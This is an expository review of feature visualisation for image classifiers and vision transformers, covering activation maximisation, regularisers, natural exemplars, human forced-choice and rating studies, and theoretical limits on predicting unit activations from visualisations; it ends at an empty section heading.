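# Evaluating feature visualisations by task performance and by visual inspection

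## What a feature visualisation is and what it is said to show

A feature visualisation is an image synthesised to strongly activate a chosen part of a neural network. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such networks work in terms people can understand, have made these images since 2009, mostly for networks that classify photographs. For example, an image made for a classifier's ladybird class tends to fill with red and black spots. The usefulness of these images is disputed, as Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) noted when they set out to measure it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

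Part of the dispute comes from treating separate questions as one. A feature visualisation can be plausible, meaning it looks meaningful to a viewer. It can be faithful, meaning it is true of how the network behaves on the inputs in question. It can also improve task performance, which is how well a person or model given the visualisation answers questions about the network that have known answers. A picture may look like a dog's head to everyone who sees it even though the network is responding to any kind of fur, and a faithful picture may be so hard to read that nobody can use it.

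### Units, channels and activations

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of pixel values, processes it through layers of neurons, and outputs a score for each class. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that image. Training on labelled photographs sets the weights. The usual training set, drawn from the ImageNet collection, has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

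In a convolutional network, the neurons of a layer are grouped into channels. All neurons in a channel apply the same weights, each at a different position, so the channel maps where some pattern occurs in the image. A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a long list of numbers. One position in that list, taken across all patches, can serve as a channel. A "unit" is the part of the network that needs explaining, usually one neuron or one channel averaged over the image. Each unit in the last layer stands for a named class, but the network's designers don't assign meanings to units in earlier layers.

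### Activation maximisation

Training adjusts the weights of a network to suit a set of images. Activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It starts from noise, an image in which every pixel has a random value. The network processes this image, and the program reads off the activation of the chosen unit. Next it computes the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels: for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if the pixel's value went up slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm behind ordinary training, delivers all these numbers in one backward pass. The program then moves every pixel a small step in the direction of the gradient and begins again with the new image, until the activation hardly rises any more. With a(x) for the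 activation of the unit on image x, and η for the step size, each round is

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Left unchecked, the procedure can often raise the activation just by making pixel values more extreme. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after every step to the average norm (overall size of the pixel values) of their dataset. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who brought the method to classifiers trained on ImageNet, subtracted a penalty instead, and most later work follows that pattern:

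x∗ = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x∗ is the finished visualisation, the image for which the bracket is largest. R(x) is the regulariser, a number that grows as the image takes on properties the researcher does not want. The researcher picks the constant λ, which sets how heavily this penalty counts against activation. Simonyan and colleagues used the squared norm of the image as R(x) and the raw score of a class as a(x). They avoided the class probability because lowering the scores of all the other classes can be enough to make it high.

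For a neuron in the first layer, before any nonlinear function, the visualisation can be worked out by hand. The activation is a(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the neuron's weights. With the squared norm as regulariser, the gradient of the whole expression is w − 2λx, which is zero at x∗ = w/(2λ). The visualisation is therefore a copy of the neuron's weights, and λ changes only the contrast. Deeper in the network there is no such formula. The activation may have many separate peaks, and the starting noise determines which one the procedure reaches. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit, in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on photograph patches of 12 by 12 pixels, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels the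 starts no longer agreed, so a single picture made for a large modern network may well show only one of several peaks.

A second difficulty is that, on full photographs, plain gradient ascent produces fine-grained speckle that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable. The speckle is related to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a network misclassify them. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) combined the remedies into what became the standard method. The method describes the image by its Fourier components, the waves of different fineness that add up to it, and rescales these so that fine detail no longer builds up fastest. Before each of 2,560 steps, it also shifts, scales and rotates the image by small random amounts, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these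 changes build up. Other groups had gone further and searched only among the outputs of a generative model trained on photographs. That gives the most realistic pictures, but, as Olah and colleagues pointed out, it may leave unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generative model.

Their recipe worked on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, but much less well on deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to visualise every ImageNet class of a vision transformer and found that the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They developed their own method, MACO, in response. Every Fourier component of an image has a magnitude, the strength of the wave, and a phase, the position of its crests. MACO fixes all magnitudes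 at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases, on the grounds that people recognise objects mainly by phase. This hard constraint replaces R(x), so λ is no longer needed. The search is still gradient ascent on a(x), but over a narrower set of images.

### Natural exemplars and sparse autoencoder features

A much simpler way to find out what activates a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activations. These are the unit's natural exemplars. They need no regulariser, they are varied, and the same ranking supplies photographs that activate the unit only moderately, which optimisation normally does not. Erhan and colleagues had considered exemplars first, but found it unclear how many to keep, how to work out what they have in common, and which part of each photograph raised the activation. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025),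 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that exemplars are limited to what the dataset contains. Still, anyone with the network and a dataset can get them with very little effort, so a feature visualisation is worth making only if it adds something to them.

Neither kind of picture helps much if the unit is a poor choice. Olah and colleagues examined one channel that responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and they took such cases as a sign that neurons may be the wrong thing to visualise. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons, so several features must share a neuron. Many researchers now look instead at the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active components. It computes a much longer vector z, in which nearly all entries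 are zero, from the layer's activation vector h, and reconstructs h as approximately Wz + b. Each entry of z corresponds to one column of W, and the feature is the direction of that column in the layer's activation space. The entry's value can replace a(x) in the objective above, so activation maximisation works the same way.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, extracted 7,680 such features from each of five vision transformers, with 38 active for any image patch. For each feature they tested, they showed people a MACO image, nine natural exemplars and heatmaps of where the feature was active. Researchers more often leave out the synthetic image. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe retrieving the most activating images or image regions as common practice, but object to relying on it alone. Two features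 can be active on nearly the same regions of the same bird photographs while one encodes the presence of a pattern and the other its density. The location of the activity can also mislead, because a transformer mixes information across the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "roaring face" feature that depended on the presence of eyes and a nose, not only on an open mouth.

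### The claims made for the method

These problems come from correlation, and the main argument for feature visualisation is that optimisation removes them. According to Olah and colleagues, optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Zhu and Cangelosi repeat the claim in almost the same words. The reasoning is that a photograph contains whatever was in front of the camera, whereas a pattern builds up in an optimised image because it raises the activation.

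This establishes that the patterns in the finished image cause a high activation there, but not that the same patterns activate the unit on photographs. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the method to a model that predicts activity in the human cortex. Their images for a brain area that responds to faces contained face-like features, but produced a predicted response about four times as high as a natural photograph of a face did. Bladon and Bent interpret these images as adversarial "super-stimuli" rather than typical examples. Testing the causal claim on ordinary inputs requires hiding or changing part of a photograph and checking whether somebody who has studied the visualisation can predict the effect on the activation.

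A narrower claim is that the method separates features that occur together in photographs. If all of a unit's exemplars show birds against a blue sky, they cannot show whether the unit responds to the bird or to the sky. An optimised image full of feathers, with no blue in it, would be a strong hint that it responds to the bird. In an example from Olah and colleagues, one visualisation of a GoogLeNet channel suggested the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element appeared to be fur. The natural exemplars supported this, since they included a spoon of similar colour and texture. The first image alone was misleading, and correcting it took a set of images and a check against photographs. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that strong regularisation, which makes images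 more realistic, can reintroduce misleading correlations, so the claim is weakest for the most realistic images. A fair test needs new images in which the two features appear separately, and a comparison group that has seen only natural exemplars.

Feature visualisations are also said to help audit models. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the general reason for wanting such help, which is that nobody can list in advance every situation in which a complex system may fail. Exemplars cannot reveal that a network has learnt to react to something missing from the available photographs, but optimisation might, because it is not tied to any dataset. Zhu and Cangelosi take a step towards auditing by using activation maximisation to construct adversarial examples that expose weaknesses in a classifier, though constructing an attack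 is different from finding an unknown fault. Fel and colleagues note that an image may have to depart from the statistics of natural images, which MACO imposes, in order to reveal a spurious feature. The direct test of the claim is to give people a network with a fault the experimenter has planted and count how often they find it.

### Levels of evaluation, forced choice and chance

For a long time, few people ran such tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much interpretability work relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the alternatives into three levels.

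Functionally grounded evaluation scores an explanation by a formal proxy, without involving people. Fel and colleagues, for example, used a measure called FID to compute how close the distribution of their visualisations is to that of real photographs of the same classes. The score is easy to compute and repeatable, but it measures realism, and they acknowledge that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well or help anybody understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

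In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. The version most relevant here is forward simulation, in which a participant receives an explanation and an input and predicts what the model does with that input. In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, such as medical diagnosis, and researchers measure whether the explanation helps them catch more errors. This is the most expensive level, and its results are the hardest to dispute. Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude that the type of evaluation should match the claim. A good FID score is therefore no evidence that a visualisation helps auditors, and success at a simplified task is only indirect evidence.

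Most experiments with people on feature visualisations use a forced-choice task, in which the participant must pick one of a fixed number of options. In the design of Borowski and colleagues the participant first studies reference images for one unit, either feature visualisations or natural exemplars. Two new photographs follow, the query images, one of which activates the unit strongly and the other hardly at all. The participant has to say which is which, and the experimenters know the answer because they have run both through the network. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "binary forced choice" for something else: people see two explanations and pick the one they find better. That has no right answer and records a preference.)

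Someone who guesses among k options, one of them correct, will be right in 1/k of the trials on average. This is the chance level, which is 50% for two options. Scores from short runs vary widely around it. With two options, a guesser gets 15 or more out of 20 trials right about one time in fifty, so experimenters need many trials to distinguish ability from guessing.

Even a score reliably above 50% does not show that the visualisation helped, since participants may be able to infer the answer from the query images alone. Borowski and colleagues therefore included two baselines, one with no reference images, to measure what people can do from the queries, and one with natural exemplars, which are easier to produce than visualisations. The nominal chance level can also be too low a baseline. In the usual form of the task, participants also see images that activate the unit least, and Colin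 and colleagues suspected that people were using these to eliminate the wrong answer. They repeated the task after replacing the most activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials on ResNet-50 and in 53.6% of 1,840 trials on a vision transformer. A score of 65% would be 15 points above chance for both networks, but only 5 points above this measured baseline for ResNet-50 and about 11 for the vision transformer.

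## Visual inspection and subjective ratings

Most published feature visualisations have never been tested in such an experiment. Usually a researcher generates images for a number of units, looks at them, names some of the units (for example, "dog head"), and publishes a selection. Researchers have often justified new methods by inspection too. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers because earlier versions of activation maximisation had produced less recognisable images, and presented the results as "qualitatively clearer, more interpretable visualizations". Inspection can establish that an image is plausible, but whether the image is also faithful depends on where its recognisable content came from.

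### The case for close inspection

Looking at images takes few resources, needs no participants, and can suggest hypotheses that nobody had in mind. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. It describes units in GoogLeNet that respond to fine detail on one side of a region and smooth texture on the other. The units confused the researchers at first, but they now think the network uses them to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. A test based on a list of familiar concepts would probably have missed these units.

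Olah and his co-authors want interpretability to be a natural science. In a passage of *Zoom In* quoted by *Distill*, an item in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, they describe two common alternatives, which are to score interpretability methods on a benchmark or to evaluate them in the style of research on human-computer interaction. Borowski and colleagues summarise the natural-science approach as studying one network extensively and making empirical claims about it that stand until someone refutes them. *Zoom In* deliberately states its own general claims strongly and labels them speculative. It follows the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

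The essay's main example is a family of "curve detectors" in an early layer, for which it gives seven arguments:

- Images optimised for these units show curves.
- The photographs that activate them most contain curves in the expected orientation.
- Artificially drawn curves activate them only near that orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly.
- When the researchers rotate a photograph, the activation of one unit falls while that of the unit for the next orientation rises.
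- The weights that feed a unit amount to a readable procedure for detecting curves.
- Later units use the curve detectors to build circles and spirals.
- A version with all its weights set by hand behaves much like the original.

Several of these checks could easily have failed, since a straight line might have activated the units or rotating the photograph might have left the activation unchanged. Olah and colleagues still do not rule out that some rare second kind of stimulus also activates the units. They accept less evidence for units in later layers, where suitable test images are much harder to draw. For a unit that seems to respond to dog heads, they consider a feature visualisation and natural exemplars together "already quite a strong argument". Most published names for units have no more support than that, and many have less.

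### How a regulariser improves an image's looks

The usual objective, a(x) − λR(x), explains why a better-looking image need not be a more faithful one. The first term depends on the unit. The regulariser R(x) depends only on the image and is the same for every unit. Suppose that x₁ is the best image at the setting λ₁ and x₂ is the best at a higher setting λ₂. Each beats the other at its own setting:

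a(x₁) − λ₁R(x₁) ≥ a(x₂) − λ₁R(x₂)

a(x₂) − λ₂R(x₂) ≥ a(x₁) − λ₂R(x₁)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(R(x₁) − R(x₂)) ≥ 0, so R(x₂) is no larger than R(x₁). The first line then implies that a(x₂) is no larger than a(x₁). As long as the search finds the best image, raising λ therefore never increases the image's regularisation penalty or how strongly it activates the unit.

The first-layer neuron, whose visualisation under the squared norm was w/(2λ), shows what happens to the picture itself. If the regulariser is instead the squared distance from some fixed, natural-looking image m, so that R(x) = ‖x − m‖², the same calculation gives

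x∗ = m + w/(2λ)

The visualisation for a neuron with weights w is the image m plus w/(2λ), so the added term shrinks as λ grows. The pictures for two neurons with weights w and v differ only by (w − v)/(2λ). At a high enough λ, they look identical and natural. A viewer who rates pictures by how natural they look will therefore prefer the setting at which they contain the least information about the neurons. Regularisers used in practice favour a class of images rather than a single image, but they carry the same risk.

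A lower activation does not in itself make an image less faithful, because photographs also activate units much less than optimised images do. Borowski and colleagues found that their synthetic images activated units about ten times as strongly as natural exemplars did. When they stopped the optimisation at the exemplars' activation level, the images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. With this method, recognisable content appeared only at activations far above those of the most activating photographs, which leaves open whether the content describes how the unit behaves on photographs.

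The image that maximises a neuron's activation can mislead even without a regulariser. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives an example from Ferenc Huszár, about a neuron that responds to Gaussian noise, which looks like the static on an untuned television. Suppose the neuron computes how probable an image is as Gaussian noise. With pixel values measured from mid-grey in standard deviations, the logarithm of that probability density is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, which is highest at x = 0, so activation maximisation would correctly return a plain grey square. But a noise image with d pixel values almost always has a norm close to √d, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Practically no sample of noise resembles the grey square, so a viewer who took the square for a typical example of what the neuron detects would be wrong.

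### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos criticise interpretability research in general. They argue that a vivid graphic can make people feel they understand a network well, whether or not it represents the network accurately. Inspection also lets researchers pick examples that exaggerate a property, deliberately or not, and people can read their own expectations into the images, as they do with inkblots in a Rorschach test. The underlying problem is that no possible image would count against the method. Researchers can call the unit a dog detector if the image resembles a dog, and if it resembles nothing, they can blame the regulariser, the random start, or a unit that mixes several features.

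The main warning about relying on visual inspection comes from saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to mark the parts of an input that mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested a range of saliency methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. Many of the maps hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the network. Outlines stand out to human viewers anyway, so the maps had seemed convincing for a reason unrelated to the network. The experiment showed that saliency maps can look plausible without being faithful to the network, but it does not by itself show that feature visualisation, a related method, has the same problem.

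We may also learn little about a network from a name that fits one of its units. Leavitt and Morcos describe a well-known "sentiment neuron" in a language network, whose activation followed the sentiment of a text. When other researchers removed the neuron, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

They propose turning impressions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Claims that an image strongly activates a unit, or that the image has certain qualities, are technically refutable but explain very little about how the network functions. They show how to improve a bad hypothesis in stages. The first version, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function, cannot be refuted because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The prediction that selective neurons exist is testable, but finding some means little without knowing how many would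 occur by chance. A better version predicts that removing such neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. It is paired with a rival hypothesis that the network stores curves as a direction across many neurons, in which case removing that direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

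The same fix works for a feature visualisation. "This unit detects dog heads" can become a prediction that hiding the head in a photograph of a dog will reduce the activation more than hiding an equally large piece of its flank. That prediction might well have failed for the channel in *Feature Visualization* whose first image suggested a dog's head but which turned out to respond to fur, and the failure would have been evidence against the label.

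Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as the necessary first step. The field has not ignored them, and according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), causal methods, which intervene on a network's internals, come closer to their standard, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. Naming a unit from its picture meets none of the further conditions that the paper sets for using interpretability in debugging, which are a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for success or failure.

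### How people read and rate the images

Inspection can be made less dependent on the researcher by having outsiders do it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. For each unit, they produced 100 images, using a generative model to keep them realistic, and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel. Five or six paid volunteers judged whether the images in each of 3,299 panels had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so. The training examples made clear that a shared colour, shape or texture did not count.

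| Layer of AlexNet | Panels | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Agreed name matched the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected layer | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output layer | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The last column covers only units for which at least 80% of volunteers saw an object. In the output layer, people who saw an object in an image nearly always named it correctly. In the hidden layers, few images looked like objects, and where people did agree on a name, it usually differed from the category of the photograph that activated the unit most. The evidence for this mismatch is limited, because 4.3% of 256 is only 11 units and each name was compared with only one photograph. The low rate of readable images may also understate how many units are understandable. A unit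 that responds purely to stripes would count as unreadable here, although Olah and his co-authors would consider it perfectly understandable.

Gale and colleagues compared these readings with measurements of how selective the units were, and concluded that a readable image does not imply a selective unit. Natural exemplars can mislead in the same way. Of the 60 photographs that most activated one hidden unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so anyone who inspected them would have called it a monarch detector. But the other 1,182 of the dataset's 1,241 correctly classified monarch photographs activated the unit less than those 60 did, and 72 of them did not activate it at all. The unit does favour monarchs, since more than four fifths of all images did not activate it, but someone who looked only at the top-ranked images would greatly overestimate how reliably it detects them.

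Borowski and colleagues showed participants a unit's synthetic images next to photographs that strongly activated it. Participants used a slider to rate how well the synthetic images explained the photographs, from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). They rated three units, one each from a low, a middle and a high layer. The ratings varied widely between participants and averaged near neutral, even though the researchers had picked units that seemed interpretable, which should have raised the ratings. In the second of two experiments, 23 participants gave ratings before and after the main task, and ratings rose significantly for only one of the three units, by a small amount. In interviews, participants described some images as intuitive and others as matching no concept they knew. Four trusted their first gut feeling more than further study, and a few found the images exhausting.

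But the same participants predicted activations from such images well above chance. An image can evidently help people who do not find it intuitive, so low ratings, like high ones, are a poor substitute for measuring task performance.

Confidence differs slightly from other impressions because it concerns a particular answer. In the experiments of Borowski and colleagues, people were more confident with natural exemplars, which also made them more accurate. Colin and colleagues found a much weaker relationship when they compared six vision transformers. Participants described features in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence correlated only weakly with how well the descriptions matched the images (0.34) and with how far the descriptions agreed with each other (0.30). Features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels, received the highest average confidence (3.68), but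 the model ranked last for how well people could locate a feature in a new image, last for agreement between descriptions, and second to last for how well the descriptions matched the images.

Average confidence for the six models ranged from 3.38 to 3.68, so DINOv2's lead is small. SigLIP, which participants described with the least confidence, also scored poorly. Participants saw exemplars and heatmaps as well as the synthetic image, so their misplaced confidence can't be attributed to the synthetic image in particular. Still, ranking the models by confidence would put DINOv2, one of the least interpretable, first.

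### Hand-picked and random units

Critics often suspect that published visualisations come from the few units for which the method works. Borowski and colleagues note that the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte raised this concern, and they tested it. Their first experiment used 45 GoogLeNet units, 36 drawn at random and nine picked for interpretability, mostly from the overview in *Feature Visualization*. The ten participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant for synthetic images (p = .18) or natural exemplars (p = .59). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the selection method had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant when p is below .05.

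This is evidence against the common criticism, but it is weaker than the two p-values suggest. With ten participants and nine hand-picked units, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. When Borowski and colleagues pooled the trials with synthetic and natural images, the hand-picked units were significantly easier (p = .035). They reasonably conclude that any effect is small, which makes it unlikely that the method helps people only with hand-picked units in this network. *Feature Visualization* also provided images for every channel, so readers could check the selection. The experiment did not examine other kinds of selection, such as keeping the best of several random starts or tuning the regulariser until the images look good.

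### Evaluation by eye in a 2026 study

Tuning by appearance remains an accepted practice. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adapted activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that generates images by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. They applied the method to the raw channels of one layer and to sparse autoencoder features from that layer. They judged the results by eye "because there is still no accepted metric for human interpretability", and cited the founding papers on feature visualisation as precedent. By then, researchers had been running forced-choice experiments on classifier units for more than five years.

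Szokalski and Modrzejewski also chose their settings by eye. They varied one group of parameters at a time and adopted a new value only when it was "visually superior". Because of the trade-off between a(x) and R(x), this procedure selects for plausible images and cannot detect a loss of faithfulness. However, one of their findings supports regularisation. For sparse autoencoder feature 14, weak settings produced a muddy texture, while stronger random shifts, rotations and rescaling produced a cable-like structure. Cables also appeared in the feature's dataset examples, which had never passed through the regulariser, so it is credible that the stronger settings helped the search escape an uninformative peak.

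Besides checking dataset examples, they repeated each visualisation from five random seeds and at up to three steps of the generation process, recorded the activations, and used the raw channels as a baseline. They also tried steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations during generation and looking at the effect on the output, but it revealed little about the features they studied closely. The seeds were more useful. During tuning, one raw channel produced a house-like shape, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the channel detected houses. The same shape then appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed, so it came from the starting noise.

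The recorded activations did not separate good visualisations from bad ones. For a raw channel that mixed fur, eyes and paws, the activation reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged this to be an adversarial peak. For sparse autoencoder feature 9984, it reached 10.6, against a normal maximum of 3 to 4, but they counted the clear picture as strong evidence of what the feature responds to. Both values are nearly three times the top of the normal range. The two cases differed in how the pictures looked, how consistent they were across seeds, and how closely they resembled the dataset examples.

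Feature 9984 is also their best argument for optimised images. Its pictures consistently show strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset examples have no object or texture in common, and only the visualisation made it obvious that their compositions follow the same diagonal. The feature is one of several showcased from outside the first 30, which were used for tuning, so it doesn't show how common such clear cases are. A viewer who has just seen diagonal strokes may also find diagonals in many pictures. Flipping the dataset examples left to right would test whether the feature responds to the diagonal. The flip keeps their content but reverses the diagonal, so the activation should fall if the interpretation is right.

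## What theory and measurements inside the network show

Predicting what a flip will do to feature 9984 means reasoning from a picture to an activation on a new image. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) worked out when such reasoning is guaranteed to succeed and found that it almost never is, unless the user already knows a great deal about the unit. They also measured whether a real network processes visualisations the way it processes photographs. Developers of new methods have mostly used automated scores instead, which measure how natural or recognisable their images are.

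### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Papers on feature visualisation often promise "understanding" without defining it. Geirhos and colleagues set a low bar: somebody who understands a unit from its visualisation should be able to predict, at least roughly, its activation on a new image. They treat the unit as a function f, which takes an image x made up of d pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The visualisation consists of the points where f is lowest and highest, with the two values:

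Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

This favours the method, because gradient ascent on a real network may find only one of several peaks. The user then applies a decoder D, which is any rule that turns these four items into a guess about f on every possible image. D can therefore represent a person or a program, however skilled. The error, ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞, is the largest gap between the guess and the true activation on any image.

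One decoder needs no insight at all. It ignores the pictures and guesses the value halfway between f_min and f_max every time. Since f never leaves that range, the guess is never wrong by more than half of it. This is Proposition 1:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every unit f, there is a unit f′ with exactly the same visualisation as f for which

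‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The theorem holds for arbitrary functions. It still holds if the user knows that f is a neural network, or even a network trained to minimise its average error.

The proof needs only two simple functions. Suppose an image has a single pixel, and a unit is lowest at x = 0, with the value 0, and highest at x = 1, with the value 1. One function with these extremes stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs in a straight line to 1. Another climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Their visualisations are the same, so any decoder makes the same guess for both at x = 0.5, where the true values are 0 and 1. Whatever the guess is, it misses one of them by at least 0.5. A small network can compute either function exactly. (Both are flat in places, so their extreme points are not unique, but a very slight slope would make them unique and hardly change the gap.)

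Theorem 2 covers an easier task, in which the user only has to decide whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Of all the results, it is the closest to the forced-choice task. For every decoder and every non-constant f, there is an f′ with the same visualisation and an image on which the decoder gives the wrong answer. The proof uses the same two functions, since at x = 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum.

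Geirhos and colleagues went on to check how much a user would have to know about f before the visualisation became reliable:

| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can the user tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
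| It consists of affine (straight or flat) pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic: it only rises, or only falls, as pixel values rise | No | No |
| It is convex: it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that success is not guaranteed, though some predictions may still succeed. A small L helps because a function that can only change slowly must climb almost steadily from its minimum to its maximum. For convex functions, a decoder might at best halve the error of the constant guess. The two rows with "Yes" are of no practical use, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and a constant does not need to be visualised.

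### Two units with the same picture

It may seem surprising that the method fails for affine functions of two inputs, which are only weighted sums plus a constant. Suppose x measures how much fur an image contains and y how clearly it shows eyes, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and compare two units:

f = 0.9x + 0.1y

g = 0.1x + 0.9y

Both f and g have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1). Their visualisations are therefore identical and show plenty of fur and clear eyes. But on a photograph with fur and no eyes, at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The user cannot tell from the maximum which of the two features matters. The maximum shows the direction of each feature's effect, because a feature with a negative weight would be missing from the picture, but not how large the effect is. The fur channel in *Feature Visualization*, whose first image included eyes, may have been such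 a case.

Geirhos and colleagues prove the two-input case using functions with the lowest point at (0, 1) and the highest at (1, 0). They mistakenly list functions with the lowest point at (0, 0) among those that a user can recover exactly, but f and g are counterexamples. The value at (0, 0) fixes the constant, and the value at (1, 1) then fixes only the sum of the two weights. Correcting this makes their negative result slightly stronger.

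A regulariser can separate the two units. If we subtract 0.5(x² + y²) from each function before maximising, the best image is (0.9, 0.1) for f and (0.1, 0.9) for g, so each image shows the weights of its function. Geirhos and colleagues accept that regularisation could make affine functions predictable in this way. This does not extend to functions in general, because we can change a(x) away from the finished image without changing that image, as long as a(x) − λR(x) stays below its value at that image.

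Measuring the activation at (1, 0) would settle the question immediately, which is the argument for intervening rather than only looking at maxima. Gu and colleagues' method changes the value of one sparse autoencoder feature instead of the input, reconstructs an image from the altered activations, and shows the user what changed. This can show that two features active in the same places have different effects.

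### How far the theorems reach

All of these results concern the worst case, so they show that a misleading f′ exists but not that training ever produces one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how often networks learn such functions, and that finding out would require a much better understanding of which functions training tends to produce. The measure of error is also worst-case, because a decoder fails if it is badly wrong on a single image, even if that image is a blend of x_min and x_max that no camera would record.

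People do predict some units well, and participants in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues scored above chance. Geirhos and colleagues explain why this does not contradict Theorem 2. A person's way of reading pictures may suit a particular unit, but for each unit that the person reads correctly, there is a possible unit with the same picture that the person would read wrongly. The experiment was also easier than the problem in the theorem, because its query images produced extremely high or low activations.

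So the participants' success must depend on something besides the pictures. People assume, for example, that a unit that responds most strongly to a dog's face will also respond to a dog's face in a different light. The theorems cannot rule out that such assumptions are right for most units in trained networks. But they do show that success depends heavily on these assumptions, and that only experiments can establish how often they are right. Users currently cannot know in advance which units they will misread.

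The theorems also assume that the user sees only the extremes. Researchers usually look at several visualisations and at natural exemplars, but according to Geirhos and colleagues this does not remove the problem, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently near them. The argument applies equally to photographs and synthetic images, so it is a reason to distrust any small set of strongly activating examples rather than to prefer natural exemplars to feature visualisations.

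If the theory is relevant to real networks, units that behave more like affine functions should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet), for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could predict activations. They started activation maximisation from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and recorded how much the gradient's direction changed between steps. For an affine unit, it would not change. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps were easier for people to predict (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = .001). The correlation weakened when they averaged over all 512 steps, and a second measure of straightness, based on the whole path from the photograph to the finished image, did not correlate with predictability (0.02, p = .86). One clear correlation is weak support when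 there are two measures and many possible numbers of steps to choose from, and Geirhos and colleagues call it preliminary.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes, and concluded that outside auditors should not rely on feature visualisation.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

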